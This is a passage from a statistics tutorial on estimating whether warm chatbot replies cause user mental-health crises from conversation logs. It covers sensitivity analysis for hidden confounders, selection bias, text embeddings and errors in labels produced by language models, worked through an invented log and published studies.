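Suppose the analyst has perfect nuisance functions, which rules out the problems in the previous section, but the log still does not record acuity. With 1,000 conversations from the harmless chatbot, a typical 95% interval for the ATE runs from −0.9 to 3.9 points, and about three-quarters of intervals include the true effect, which is zero. With 10,000 conversations, which give the interval of 0.8 to 2.3 points reported earlier, only about 2% of intervals include zero. With a million conversations, the typical interval is 1.45 to 1.60 points, and almost none include zero.

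As the log grows, the intervals narrow around the adjusted gap of 1.52 points, as the theorem guarantees, so the analyst with the small log is more likely to report an interval that contains the true effect. At a million conversations, the standard error is 0.04 points and the confounding bias is 39 times as large, but the output includes only the standard error.

Sensitivity analysis uses assumptions to add the missing uncertainty about hidden confounders. The analyst assumes a hidden confounder of a certain strength, calculates how far it could move the estimate, and finds the strength at which the conclusion would fail. There are several ways to measure strength, and the choice can considerably change how strong the same confounder appears.

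### Risk ratios and the E-value

The method began with research on smoking. Hammond and Horn found that smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic factor behind both smoking and lung cancer might explain the difference. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that such a factor would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Ding and VanderWeele (2015) strengthened the argument in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*.

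We can derive their formula for a yes-or-no confounder such as acuity. Suppose the exposure has no effect, the confounder multiplies the risk of harm by γ, and shares p₁ of the exposed cases and p₀ of the unexposed cases have it. The analyst will see a risk ratio of

(1 + (γ − 1)p₁) / (1 + (γ − 1)p₀)

In the distress group, γ is 18%/2% = 9, p₁ is 900/1,400 and p₀ is 100/600. The formula gives 2.63, which equals the observed ratio of 12.3% to 4.7%.

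An analyst who has never measured acuity doesn't know p₁ and p₀, but can limit their ratio. If the confounder is at most R times as common among the exposed, the expression is largest when every exposed case has it, so p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/R. It then becomes

Rγ / (R + γ − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele call this the bounding factor, and prove that the true risk ratio is at least the observed risk ratio divided by the bounding factor. The result holds for any number of hidden confounders with any number of categories. In this general case, R is the largest value, across categories, of a category's share of the exposed divided by its share of the unexposed, and γ is the largest ratio of harm risks between two categories at the same exposure.

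A confounder with R = γ = 2 has a bounding factor of 1.33, so the true ratio in the distress group would be at least 2.63/1.33 = 1.97, and such a confounder could not explain the whole association. For acuity, R is 3.9 and γ is 9, which gives a bounding factor of 2.93. That exceeds the observed ratio of 2.63, so acuity is strong enough to produce the whole association.

The E-value, as VanderWeele and Ding later named it, is the strength at which a confounder with R = γ could just explain an observed risk ratio RR:

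E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for the distress group is 2.63 + √(2.63 × 1.63) = 4.7. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.9, and the E-value for its lower limit is 3.0. With a hundred times as much data, the lower limit's E-value would rise to 4.5, and even more data could bring it closer to 4.7 but not above it.

The E-value of 4.7 is the minimum for both of a confounder's ratios only when the two are equal. A confounder can have one ratio below 4.7 if the other is far enough above it. Acuity's ratio with warm replies (R) is 3.9, so its ratio with the outcome (γ) needs to reach 6.1. It is 9, so the E-value does not rule out acuity. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* follows common usage and defines the E-value as the minimum strength of association a confounder must have with both the outcome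 and the exposure. Taken literally, that definition would wrongly rule out acuity because 3.9 is below 4.7.

DML usually reports a difference in risk rather than a ratio. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* obtains the ratio by dividing the adjusted risk with exposure by the adjusted risk without it. For the whole invented log, these risks are 3.26% and 1.73%, so the ratio is 1.88 and the E-value is 3.2. This E-value is lower than the distress group's because four fifths of the conversations show no association.

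This kind of argument works best for smoking. Ding and VanderWeele calculate an E-value of 20.95 for Hammond and Horn's estimate and 15.52 for its lower confidence limit. Even a gene that satisfied Cornfield's condition with both ratios at 10.73 would leave a true risk ratio of at least 1.91. A gene with ratios near 21 is hard to imagine, but it is easy to imagine that people in acute distress are five times as likely to have a crisis as people in mild distress.

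### Rosenbaum's Γ

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed limiting only the link between the confounder and the exposure. Take two cases with equal recorded covariates but different values of U. Their odds of exposure may differ by at most a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | X, U = u) / odds(A = 1 | X, U = u′) ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means that U has no influence on the exposure once X is accounted for, which is unconfoundedness. In the distress group, the odds of a warm reply are 9 to 1 for acute users and 1 to 1 for mild ones, so acuity has a Γ of 9. Γ does not limit how well U predicts harm.

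To bound the effect, the analyst has to fill in the outcomes that weren't observed, which Manski's bounds set to their extremes. Γ limits how extreme these values can be. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the users who got no warm reply had got one, their odds of a crisis would be at least the odds among users who did get one, divided by Γ. If the users who got a warm reply had not got one, their odds would be at most Γ times the odds among users who didn't.

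If Γ = 2 in the distress group, the 30% of users without a warm reply would have had a crisis rate of at least 6.5% with one, instead of the 12.3% that unconfoundedness implies. If everyone got a warm reply, the crisis rate would be at least 0.7 × 12.3% + 0.3 × 6.5% = 10.6%. By the same steps, it would be at most 7.6% if nobody did. So the effect is at least 2.9 points, after rounding, compared with an unadjusted difference of 7.6 points for the group.

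The lower bound reaches zero when Γ equals the observed odds ratio, 2.86. At that value, the unobserved outcomes can have the rates they would have if the reply had no effect. The lower bound on the ATE over the whole log reaches zero at a smaller Γ, about 2.15, because Γ also allows hidden confounding among the ordinary conversations, where warm replies might then be protective.

Yadlowsky and colleagues estimate such bounds with machine learning and cross-fitting. For a general outcome, they fit the worst-case prediction with a squared loss that weights errors on one side Γ times as heavily as errors on the other. They combine the predictions in a formula that, like AIPW, has no first-order sensitivity to nuisance errors. The formula reduces to AIPW at Γ = 1, but at higher values the interval keeps a positive width however large the log becomes.

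A weakness of Γ is that it describes the most extreme pair of users rather than typical ones. With Γ = 9, the effect in the distress group could be anything from −14 to +24 points, a far wider range than acuity's actual bias of 7.6 points. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a normally distributed confounder that shifts the log-odds of exposure by 0.1 per standard deviation. Its influence is tiny, but a normal distribution has no maximum, so for any finite Γ there are two people who differ enough to exceed it. The true Γ is therefore infinite, and the bound is useless. According to the same paper, limits on worst-case risk ratios, such as Ding and VanderWeele's, can fail in a similar way. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) addresses this problem by limiting the average strength of confounding instead of its maximum.

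### The omitted-variable bound

Chernozhukov and colleagues start by asking what determines the bias. An analyst who has no data on acuity will get both the crisis predictions and the propensities wrong, even with an unlimited sample. The bias comes from the overlap between these two errors, which resembles the product of errors in the previous section.

Let g be the crisis rate given the reply, X and U, and let g_s be the rate given only the reply and X. Let α be the weight that AIPW would put on each residual if it knew U, which for the ATE is A/π(X,U) − (1 − A)/(1 − π(X,U)). Let α_s be the same weight with π(X) in place of π(X,U). The true ATE is the average of g × α, and the adjusted gap is the average of g_s × α_s. Write g as g_s plus an error, and α as α_s plus an error, and multiply out. The mixed terms vanish because each error averages to zero among cases with the same reply and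 the same X. What remains is

ATE − adjusted gap = E[(g − g_s)(α − α_s)]

The size of this bias equals

|ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

The factors have the following meanings, with values for acuity in the invented log:

- S is a scale that the analyst can estimate from the log. It is the square root of E[(Y − g_s)²] × E[α_s²], so it grows with the unexplained variation in harm and with the size of the weights. Here it is 0.50.
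- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variance in harm that U explains, once we know the reply and X. For acuity it is 4.0%.
- C_D² measures how much better U predicts the exposure. For the ATE it is the relative increase in the average of 1/(π(1 − π)) when the propensity takes U into account. Acuity raises that average from 9.84 to 10.40, so C_D² is 5.7%.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors in g_s and α_s. Its size is 0.63 here.

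The product is 0.63 × 0.20 × 0.24 × 0.50, or 1.5 points, which is the entire spurious gap. An analyst who could put bounds on C_Y and C_D but knew nothing about ρ would set ρ to 1. The bias could then be as large as 2.4 points, and the ATE could lie anywhere from −0.9 to 3.9.

A strong confounder doesn't always cause a large bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which the confounder U is normal with mean zero, the exposure equals U², and the outcome depends on U. U completely determines the exposure and explains all the variation in the outcome that the exposure doesn't, but U and U² are uncorrelated, so ρ and the bias are both zero.

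C_D² has no upper limit, so analysts usually report C_D²/(1 + C_D²), a share between 0 and 1. The definition of this share depends on the estimand. For the ATE, acuity's share is 5.4%. For the partially linear coefficient, the share is the fraction of the exposure's remaining variance that U explains, and acuity's is 7.0%. For the ATT, the share is based on the average odds of exposure, which acuity raises from 0.56 to 1.09, so acuity's share is 49%. A claim that hidden confounders explain "at most 5% of the exposure" therefore means little unless the analyst names the estimand.

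The analyst can drop the limits on ρ and C_Y by setting both to 1 and still get a finite bound, but must always put some limit on C_D. If the analyst allows the share to reach 100%, the bound becomes infinite, and for a yes-or-no harm only Manski's bounds are left.

### The robustness value

The robustness value compresses the bound into one number, much as the E-value does for risk ratios. It is the smallest r such that a confounder with a share of r on both the harm side and the exposure side could bring the estimate to zero, with |ρ| at 1. If K is the estimate divided by S, then r solves r²/(1 − r) = K². Nakakita and Hoshino (2026), in *Bayesian Robustness Values for Modern Causal Panel Estimators via Riesz Representations*, write the solution as

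r = ½ (√(K⁴ + 4K²) − K²)

For the invented log, K is 0.0152/0.50 = 0.030 and the robustness value is 3.0%. The robustness value for bringing the lower confidence limit to zero, rather than the estimate, is below 2%. DML supplies the estimate, S and the standard errors, provided the machine-learning predictions converge fast enough.

A confounder below r on both sides can't explain away the estimate, but one above r on both sides might, depending on ρ. If a confounder is above r on one side and below it on the other, the analyst has to use the full formula.

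Three percent sounds negligible, and for a rare yes-or-no harm that impression is wrong in an unhelpful direction. Acuity multiplies the risk of a crisis by nine, yet it explains only 4.0% of the remaining variance, because 82% of acutely distressed users have no crisis and nobody can say which ones will. A reader who thinks of 4% as a weak confounder would dismiss the very one that produced the result. The same confounder looks much more formidable as a risk ratio:

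| Measure | Enough to explain the gap | Acuity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratios, distress group | 4.7 with both, if equal | 3.9 with warm replies, 9 with crises |
| Γ, distress group | 2.9 | 9 |
| Shares explained, whole log | 3.0% of both, if equal | 5.4% for warm replies, 4.0% for crises |

All of these strengths are measured after accounting for the recorded covariates. If the analyst adds a good summary of the user's wording to X, and the wording reveals most of the acuity, the part of acuity that remains hidden will be a weaker confounder.

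### Benchmarks and why they can mislead

An analyst still has to decide how strong a hidden confounder could plausibly be. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) states that the data provide no evidence about U. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a precise version of this claim for normally distributed data in a partially linear model. For any ρ and any two shares below 100%, they construct a hidden confounder that has exactly those values and leaves the observed distribution unchanged.

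Outside facts can sometimes give a reasonable limit on hidden confounding. In the 401(k) study, firms that offer the retirement plan may differ from others in unrecorded ways, above all in how generously they match employees' contributions. Employers often match up to 5% of salary. Chernozhukov and colleagues assume that unrecorded firm differences could explain as much variation in assets as three years of full matching, or about 4% of the remaining variance, and about 3% of the remaining variance in eligibility. The partially linear estimate is $9,002, with a robustness value of 5.4%. Under the assumed confounding, the bias is at most $4,196 and the lower confidence limit is $2,497, still above zero.

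When no such facts are available, analysts often use benchmarking. They remove a recorded covariate, refit the models, and measure how much explanatory power each loses. They then ask what would happen if a hidden confounder added as much as that covariate did. In the 401(k) data, a hidden confounder as strong as income could overturn the result, while one a quarter as strong could not. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that unrecorded features of a firm are unlikely to matter as much as income when people choose a job. They also find that no recorded covariate has a |ρ| above one half, which suggests that setting |ρ| to 1 is cautious.

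A hidden confounder need not resemble anything in the log. Companies record what is easy to record or useful for running the service, and neither has much to do with what drives a mental-health crisis. Suppose the invented log also contained the hour of day, and that it accounted for half a percent on each side. A hidden confounder as strong as the hour could move the estimate by 0.25 points, and one five times as strong could move it by 1.3 points, which is still less than the gap of 1.5. A researcher could then truthfully call the estimate robust to a confounder five times as strong as time of day, even though the effect is spurious.

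Using topic as the benchmark gives a very different answer. A hidden confounder as strongly linked to warm replies and to the harm as topic is could move the estimate by more than 12 points, mainly because topic predicts warm replies so well. The analyst would be right to find this alarming, yet the benchmark still understates acuity's link to the harm, at 2.8% against 4.0%. The conclusion therefore depends on which covariates the company chose to record and which of them the analyst uses as benchmarks.

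Methodologists have become more cautious about benchmarks. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that researchers can't use them to rule out confounding. Nakakita and Hoshino treat benchmarks as exploratory unless several conditions hold, including that the benchmarks plausibly exceed the strength of the hidden confounder. They also find that noise in the recorded covariates makes benchmarks too small. In their simulations, when the reliability of the covariates fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the median benchmark on the exposure side fell to 81% of its true size. This problem can arise with chat logs whenever a classifier estimates traits such as topic or mood.

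For data that follow the same people over time, *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) suggests a comparison that depends less on the choice of covariates. The analyst measures the confounding that shows up before the exposure, when the exposure can't yet have had an effect, and assumes that the confounding afterwards is no stronger. This might be possible with a chat log that links each user's conversations. But the assumption would be doubtful if users start seeking warm replies because their condition has just got worse.

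### The Booking.com study

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Booking.com. The company wanted to know whether buying an extra product with accommodation, such as a taxi transfer, leads customers to make more accommodation bookings over the next six months. Loyal customers probably do more of both, and the company's data only partly capture loyalty. The problem has the same structure as the one with warm replies and acuity, except that the outcome is a benefit instead of a harm.

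The real analysis covered more than 20 million trips. To protect confidentiality, the published numbers come from simulated data, for which the right answer is known. DML gives an ATT of 0.123 extra bookings, with a 95% interval from 0.107 to 0.139. The robustness value is 5.4%, or 4.8% after allowing for sampling error.

Bach and colleagues preferred membership of the company's loyalty scheme as a benchmark because it is similar to loyalty. A hidden confounder of that strength would explain 11.0% on the outcome side and 0.3% on the exposure side. The first figure is above the robustness value and the second is below it, so they need the full formula, which gives an ATT of at least 0.084, with a lower confidence limit of 0.071. They read this as evidence for a positive effect that is robust to confounding of similar strength.

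The true ATT in the simulation is 0.070, so the qualitative conclusion is right. As Bach and colleagues point out, the lower confidence limit is also much closer to the true value than the original estimate is. But the true value lies below the lower bound, and even slightly below the confidence limit, which was meant to allow for sampling error too. Hidden confounding in the simulated data was apparently stronger than the benchmark, although the analysts had picked a covariate that resembled the confounder they were worried about. If the true effect had been 0.01, the same analysis would have led to a wrong conclusion.

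In the real analysis, the team also tried a benchmark that combined all its proxies for loyalty, and the lower bound became negative. Data scientists and domain experts judged confounding that strong implausible and concluded that the effect was positive and fairly robust. They may well have been right, but they had to rely on their judgement because the data were compatible with either conclusion. Bach and colleagues report that the exercise improved discussions with business staff by replacing a vague worry about loyalty with the question of how strong its influence could be.

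### What such a result certifies

A sensitivity analysis makes the claim about hidden confounders conditional. For the invented log, an analyst could truthfully certify that no hidden confounder accounts for the whole adjusted gap unless its share reaches 3.0% on at least one side. This statement is true even though warm replies have no effect in that log, because acuity's share exceeds 3.0% on both sides.

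Ding and VanderWeele explain that "without assumptions" in their title refers to calculating how strong a confounder must be to explain an association, which requires no assumption about the confounder. Claiming that the association survives because confounders are no stronger than some value does require an assumption about how strong they can be. A certificate that the link between warm replies and crises is not due to confounding therefore needs such an assumption.

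Whether anyone should accept the argument depends on how the threshold compares with what people know about the harm. Clinicians could easily name unrecorded traits that raise the risk of a crisis several times over and also show in how a person writes, so an E-value of 4.7 offers little protection. An E-value of 20 would be a serious argument. For a developer, the range of effects at several stated strengths of confounding may be more useful, since the true effect could be smaller or larger than the estimate. With confounding as strong as acuity, the invented log is compatible with an effect of 3.9 points, more than twice the estimate, which an analyst would miss by looking only at the lower end of the range.

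Outside evidence can show that an assumed limit on hidden confounding is too low. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) compares observational data with a randomised trial to derive a lower bound on Γ, the strength of the hidden confounding. If that bound is 3, a certificate that assumed Γ was at most 2 is invalid. The comparison assumes that the trial's results carry over to the observational population, and it misses confounding that cancels out on average. Hidden confounding could also be arbitrarily strong among the kinds of people the trial did not cover.

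## How conversation logs are collected and labelled, and which assumptions that breaks

So far, the invented log has contained every conversation, with one per user, and every warm reply and crisis has been labelled correctly. Real logs omit some conversations, include several from the same user, and contain labelling errors. Each of these problems can create or hide an association, even if the analyst has dealt with confounding by acuity.

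### Who gets into the log

Two studies from 2026 have nearly opposite weaknesses. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025 to estimate how often a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The study found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300.

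This sample represents ordinary use of Claude well but contains little information about harm. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow users across conversations, and they mostly rated the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, as the researchers say, because people who regret something may never return to tell Claude.

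In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group, and left out histories without evidence of delusions. The 391,562 messages show in detail what such cases look like, but there is no comparison group. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, for example, and we cannot tell from the study whether unharmed users see less of this.

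When harm happens offline, uneven reporting can bias an association in either direction. Suppose 18% of acutely distressed users have a crisis whatever the reply, and the company learns of a crisis only if the user mentions it in the chat. If 60% of users in crisis mention it after a warm reply, and 30% after other replies, the logged crisis rates are 10.8% and 5.4%, so warm replies appear to double the risk. Such a difference in reporting is plausible because affectionate conversations tend to be long, which gives users more chances to mention a crisis.

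### Selection on a common consequence

The bias can be much larger when the exposure and the harm both affect whether a conversation stays in the log. For example, 1% of the 8,000 ordinary conversations end in a crisis, whether or not the reply was warm. The company deletes most old conversations, but it keeps all those with a warm reply for a team studying tone, and all those that end in a crisis for its lawyers. It also keeps a random 5% of the rest.

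| Ordinary conversations kept | Warm reply | Other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 8 of 8 | 72 of 72 |
| No crisis | 792 of 792 | 356 of 7,128 |
| Crisis rate in the log | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Warm replies now look strongly protective, because a conversation without one must be in the log for some other reason, often the crisis. Statisticians call this selection on a common consequence, or collider bias.

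The direction depends on the retention rates. Write s₁₁ for the share of conversations that the company keeps among those with both a warm reply and a crisis, s₁₀ for warm replies without a crisis, s₀₁ for crises without a warm reply, and s₀₀ for neither. Selection multiplies the odds ratio between warmth and crisis by

(s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

In the table, this factor is 0.05. If either warmth or a crisis is enough to keep a conversation in the data, the factor is below 1 and warm replies look safer than they are. If people mainly come forward when both occurred, as they might in a support group for people harmed by affectionate chatbots, the factor is above 1. If the data include 50% of conversations with both warmth and a crisis and 5% of all others, the factor is 10, and the crisis rates become 9.2% with warm replies and 1.0% without.

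Sharma and colleagues faced a similar selection problem when they studied trends. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and they warn that this sample may over-represent problematic interactions. An analyst looking for harm in it would also have to worry that users may rate a conversation either because they liked a warm reply or because something went wrong.

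Adjusting for covariates does not remove the bias, because it arises among conversations with the same covariates. Weighting each conversation by the inverse of its retention rate does, if the rates are known. In the table, counting each of the 356 randomly kept conversations 20 times restores the original rates. To make this possible, the company has to record its retention rules and keep a random sample of conversations that nobody flagged, which reduces users' privacy. The bias is less serious if people opt in before they start chatting, as with public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, because the replies cannot influence that choice. The results may still not apply to people who would refuse.

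### When the outcome is known for only some users

A company could look for harm outside the log by following users up, but it would reach only some of them. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, extend DML to data in which everyone's exposure and covariates are known but only some people's outcomes are. Let π_a(X) be the probability of exposure a, s_a(X) the probability of learning the outcome after that exposure, and μ_a(X) the predicted crisis rate. The analyst averages

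μ_a(X) + 1{A = a, Y known} × (Y − μ_a(X)) / (π_a(X) × s_a(X))

where 1{ } equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average for a = 1 minus the average for a = 0 is the ATE.

The formula extends AIPW with a second weight, for the chance of follow-up. Suppose an acutely distressed user had a 10% chance of not getting a warm reply, and the company reaches 20% of such users. Each user it reaches who didn't get a warm reply then counts 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 times, so a few people can dominate the estimate. Bjelac and colleagues find in simulations that estimators which divide by estimated probabilities are very sensitive to tuning. They get more stable results from a random forest that learns the combined weight directly. They also applied this method to the gender wage gap in the United States, where some people's wages are missing, and estimated a larger gap than a standard DML estimator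 that ignored the selection.

The formula assumes that, given the exposure and covariates, the chance of learning the outcome is unrelated to the outcome. The retention rule in the table violates this because it depends on the crisis. Bjelac and colleagues bound the bias from an unrecorded factor that influences both follow-up and harm. They use the omitted-variable formula from the previous section, replacing the confounder's link to the exposure with the factor's link to follow-up. But they assume that this factor is unrelated to the exposure given the covariates. Acuity would probably affect exposure, follow-up and harm, since acutely distressed users get more warm replies, may be harder to reach and have more crises. Bjelac and colleagues leave that case to future work.

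### What an embedding leaves out

The invented log has no variable for acuity, but a real log would contain the user's wording, which conveys it. An analyst might therefore adjust for the text, usually by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text.

*Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that DML targets a different quantity when an embedding replaces the full text. Even if the full text is enough to remove confounding, this quantity differs from the causal effect by the omitted-variable bias described in the previous section, and the hidden confounder is whatever the embedding discards. In the invented log, an embedding that captures topic but blurs acuity gives a gap of 1.5 points, the same as if the company had never stored the prompts.

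The bias is zero if the embedding preserves everything that matters for either the harm or the exposure. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that nobody can reliably check this from the embedding, because the check requires learning from the full text, the step the embedding was meant to replace. They recommend a sensitivity analysis, benchmarked by deleting a whole part of the data, such as the images or the text. They also warn against tuning the embedding on the log and then treating it as fixed. It is safe to choose from a fixed menu of embeddings inside the cross-fitting folds, or to choose the embedding on a separate part of the sample.

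An embedding can also make π and m hard to learn. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, observe that an embedding's coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating it preserves the information. After a random rotation, a function that depended on three coordinates will depend on nearly all the coordinates. This weakens the case for methods such as the lasso, which assume that only a few coordinates matter, and for decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. Texts may vary in far fewer directions than an embedding has coordinates, which makes the functions easier to learn, but with 30 directions the smoothness condition given earlier still requires them to have about 15 derivatives. Schulte and colleagues argue that neural networks can learn fast enough if the functions are also built from simpler functions of a few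 variables.

An analyst can instead use language models to make the nuisance predictions from the text. *DoubleLingo* (Veljanovski and Wood-Doughty, 2024) did this within DML and reduced the relative error of the estimated effect by 10.4% compared with existing methods. The gain is modest and applies only to recorded confounding.

### Text that gives the exposure away

A richer representation can also damage overlap. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider whether a polite email gets a faster response than a rude one. The email's text reveals confounders such as its topic, but it also determines whether the email is polite. Every propensity given the full text is therefore 0 or 1, and AIPW would have to divide by zero. The same problem arises when an analyst of a chat log embeds the whole conversation, including the reply whose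 warmth is under study.

Gui and Veitch's remedy is to keep only the part of the text that helps to predict the outcome:

1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with one output for exposed texts and another for unexposed texts.
2. Reduce each text to these two predictions.
3. Estimate the propensity from the two predictions alone.
4. Put the predictions and propensities into a standard DML estimator.

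In the invented log, a perfect outcome model would predict a crisis risk of 1% for ordinary conversations, 2% for mild distress and 18% for acute distress, with or without a warm reply. Each group has a different predicted risk, so the propensities given the predictions are 10%, 50% and 90%. Overlap holds, and the adjusted gap is zero.

The method assumes that the text contains all the common causes of exposure and outcome, that readers perceive the exposure as the writer intended it, and that overlap holds once the analyst discards the words that only signal the exposure. It also relies heavily on the outcome model, whose error must shrink faster than N^(−1/4). If that model fails to capture acuity, the propensity model can't correct for it, because its only inputs are the outcome model's predictions. A language model could easily fail to capture acuity with only 280 crises among 10,000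 conversations.

*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) measures how quickly overlap disappears. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the exposure from a representation. A conversation with a propensity between α and 1 − α has at least an α chance of being misclassified by any classifier, so the share of such conversations is at most R/α. If a classifier predicts warm replies from an embedding with 1% errors, no more than 10% of conversations have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. In the invented log, someone who knew topic and acuity but had not seen the reply would still guess its tone wrongly 14% of the time, so an error rate of 1% would show that the embedding contains more than the confounders.

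Neubrander and colleagues remove the words that define the exposure before they create the representation. They prove that overlap still holds if the remaining text contains no information about the exposure beyond what the confounders contain. Deleting words destroys context, so for language models they replace each of these words with a mask instead. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the masks themselves can reveal the exposure, for instance if only exposed texts contain any.

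Removing all information that predicts the exposure would be a mistake, because confounders predict it too. If an analyst removed everything in the prompts that predicts whether the reply will be warm, they would also remove topic and acuity, and the adjusted gap would return to the raw 6.9 points.

For a single reply, the simplest precaution is to adjust for the prompt but not the reply. The estimate then applies to warm replies as the chatbot writes them, including any other features that come with warmth, such as length or flattery. None of these remedies helps if the chatbot answers every acutely distressed prompt warmly.

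### What random label errors do

No one can read a million conversations, so a language model usually labels which replies were warm and which users had a crisis. The harmful chatbot's 2,000 distress conversations illustrate the effect of labelling mistakes. Crises follow 12.3% of the 1,400 warm replies and 4.7% of the 600 others. The labelling model mislabels 20% of the warm replies and 10% of the others, at the same rates whether or not a crisis followed.

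The 1,180 replies labelled warm then include 60 that were not warm, or 5%. The 820 labelled as other include 280 warm ones, or 34%. The crisis rates become 11.9% and 7.3%, so the gap shrinks from 7.6 points to 4.6. This 39% reduction, which statisticians call attenuation, is the sum of the two shares of wrong labels. Errors in numerical scores do not always cause attenuation, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates. Random noise in the scores flattens a regression slope, but a labeller that overrates the warmth of every reply by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged.

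Random errors in a harm label also weaken an association, especially when the harm is rare. If one user in 300 is in severe difficulty and the labelling model wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, there are three false positives for every true case. If an exposure then doubles the risk to one in 150, and the model detects 90% of true cases, the labelled rate rises only from 1.3% to 1.6%, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2. Moore and colleagues read every message that their model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones.

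When the mislabelled variable is a confounder, random error can make an association too large instead. If a model labelled acuity in the invented log and got 20% of distress conversations wrong at random, adjusting for topic and this label would still leave a spurious gap of 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for topic alone. The label would remove only about a quarter of the bias left after adjusting for topic, because each labelled group would still mix acute and mild users. Its 80% accuracy is close to the 77.9% that Moore and colleagues measured for their labels overall.

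### When label errors depend on the harm

Labelling errors that depend on the outcome can create an association where none exists. Suppose the labelling model reads the whole transcript of each of the 8,000 ordinary conversations in the earlier example, where the crisis rate is 1% for both kinds of reply. It labels every warm reply correctly, but it also labels other replies as warm 2% of the time when no crisis follows and 10% of the time when one does, because the ending makes an ambiguous reply look more emotional. In the labelled data, crises follow 1.6% of warm replies and 0.9% of others. Warm replies therefore appear to raise the risk by 74%, even though 98% of the labels are correct.

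Egami and Shin (2026) point out in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that labels with over 90% accuracy can still bias results substantially, because their errors are often related to the other variables in the analysis. This could affect the Claude study. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but a one-level error can change a rating from mild to moderate or the reverse. They also found that conversations in which the user was more vulnerable had more potential for distortion. The same model rated vulnerability and distortion potential from the same transcript, so dramatic wording might have raised both ratings and accounted for some of that link.

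The clearest measurements of such errors come from job adverts. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not, and estimated the pay gap between remote and on-site jobs. The model rarely labelled an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. It tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings were for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. The estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. In 200 resamples of the data, the 95% interval never contained the corrected value.

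These labels would have passed a typical quality check, which samples only the flagged cases and counts how many are right. Farahat recommends auditing both flagged and unflagged cases, with readers who can't see the outcome. For a chat log, this means cutting the transcript off after the reply. The labelling model should see the same shortened transcript, which prevents the error in the example above. The audit takes a lot of reading because misses are scattered through a very large unflagged group. In Farahat's data, one audited record could represent 300 records.

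### Correcting the labels and what it costs

The analyst can combine such an audit with the full set of machine labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes design-based supervised learning, which uses a sample of human labels to correct for the model's errors, through a doubly robust formula much like AIPW. The probability that a human reads a conversation replaces the propensity, and the researchers know this probability because they draw the sample themselves. The method requires no assumptions about the model's errors, but the human labels must be correct.

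*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that the correction makes intervals wide, despite the large number of machine labels, and that real effects are therefore easier to miss. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5–10% of the texts. For the invented log, that is 500 to 1,000 conversations, and a random 500 would contain about 14 crises. For the Claude study, it would be at least 75,000 conversations, which people would have to read despite the privacy rules. Oversampling suspected crises would put more crises in the labelled sample, but it would not solve the privacy problem.

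Egami and Shin's method needs no human labels. It combines at least three imperfect labellers, such as different language models, and infers each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement. The method assumes that the labellers' errors are independent given the true label and recorded features of the text. The labellers may all do worse on long or difficult texts, provided those features capture the difficulty. The correction for labelling errors fails if every model mistakes the same kind of sarcasm for warmth and the features do not reveal the sarcasm. With more than three labellers, the analyst can partly test the independence assumption.

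### Repeated users, model versions and drift

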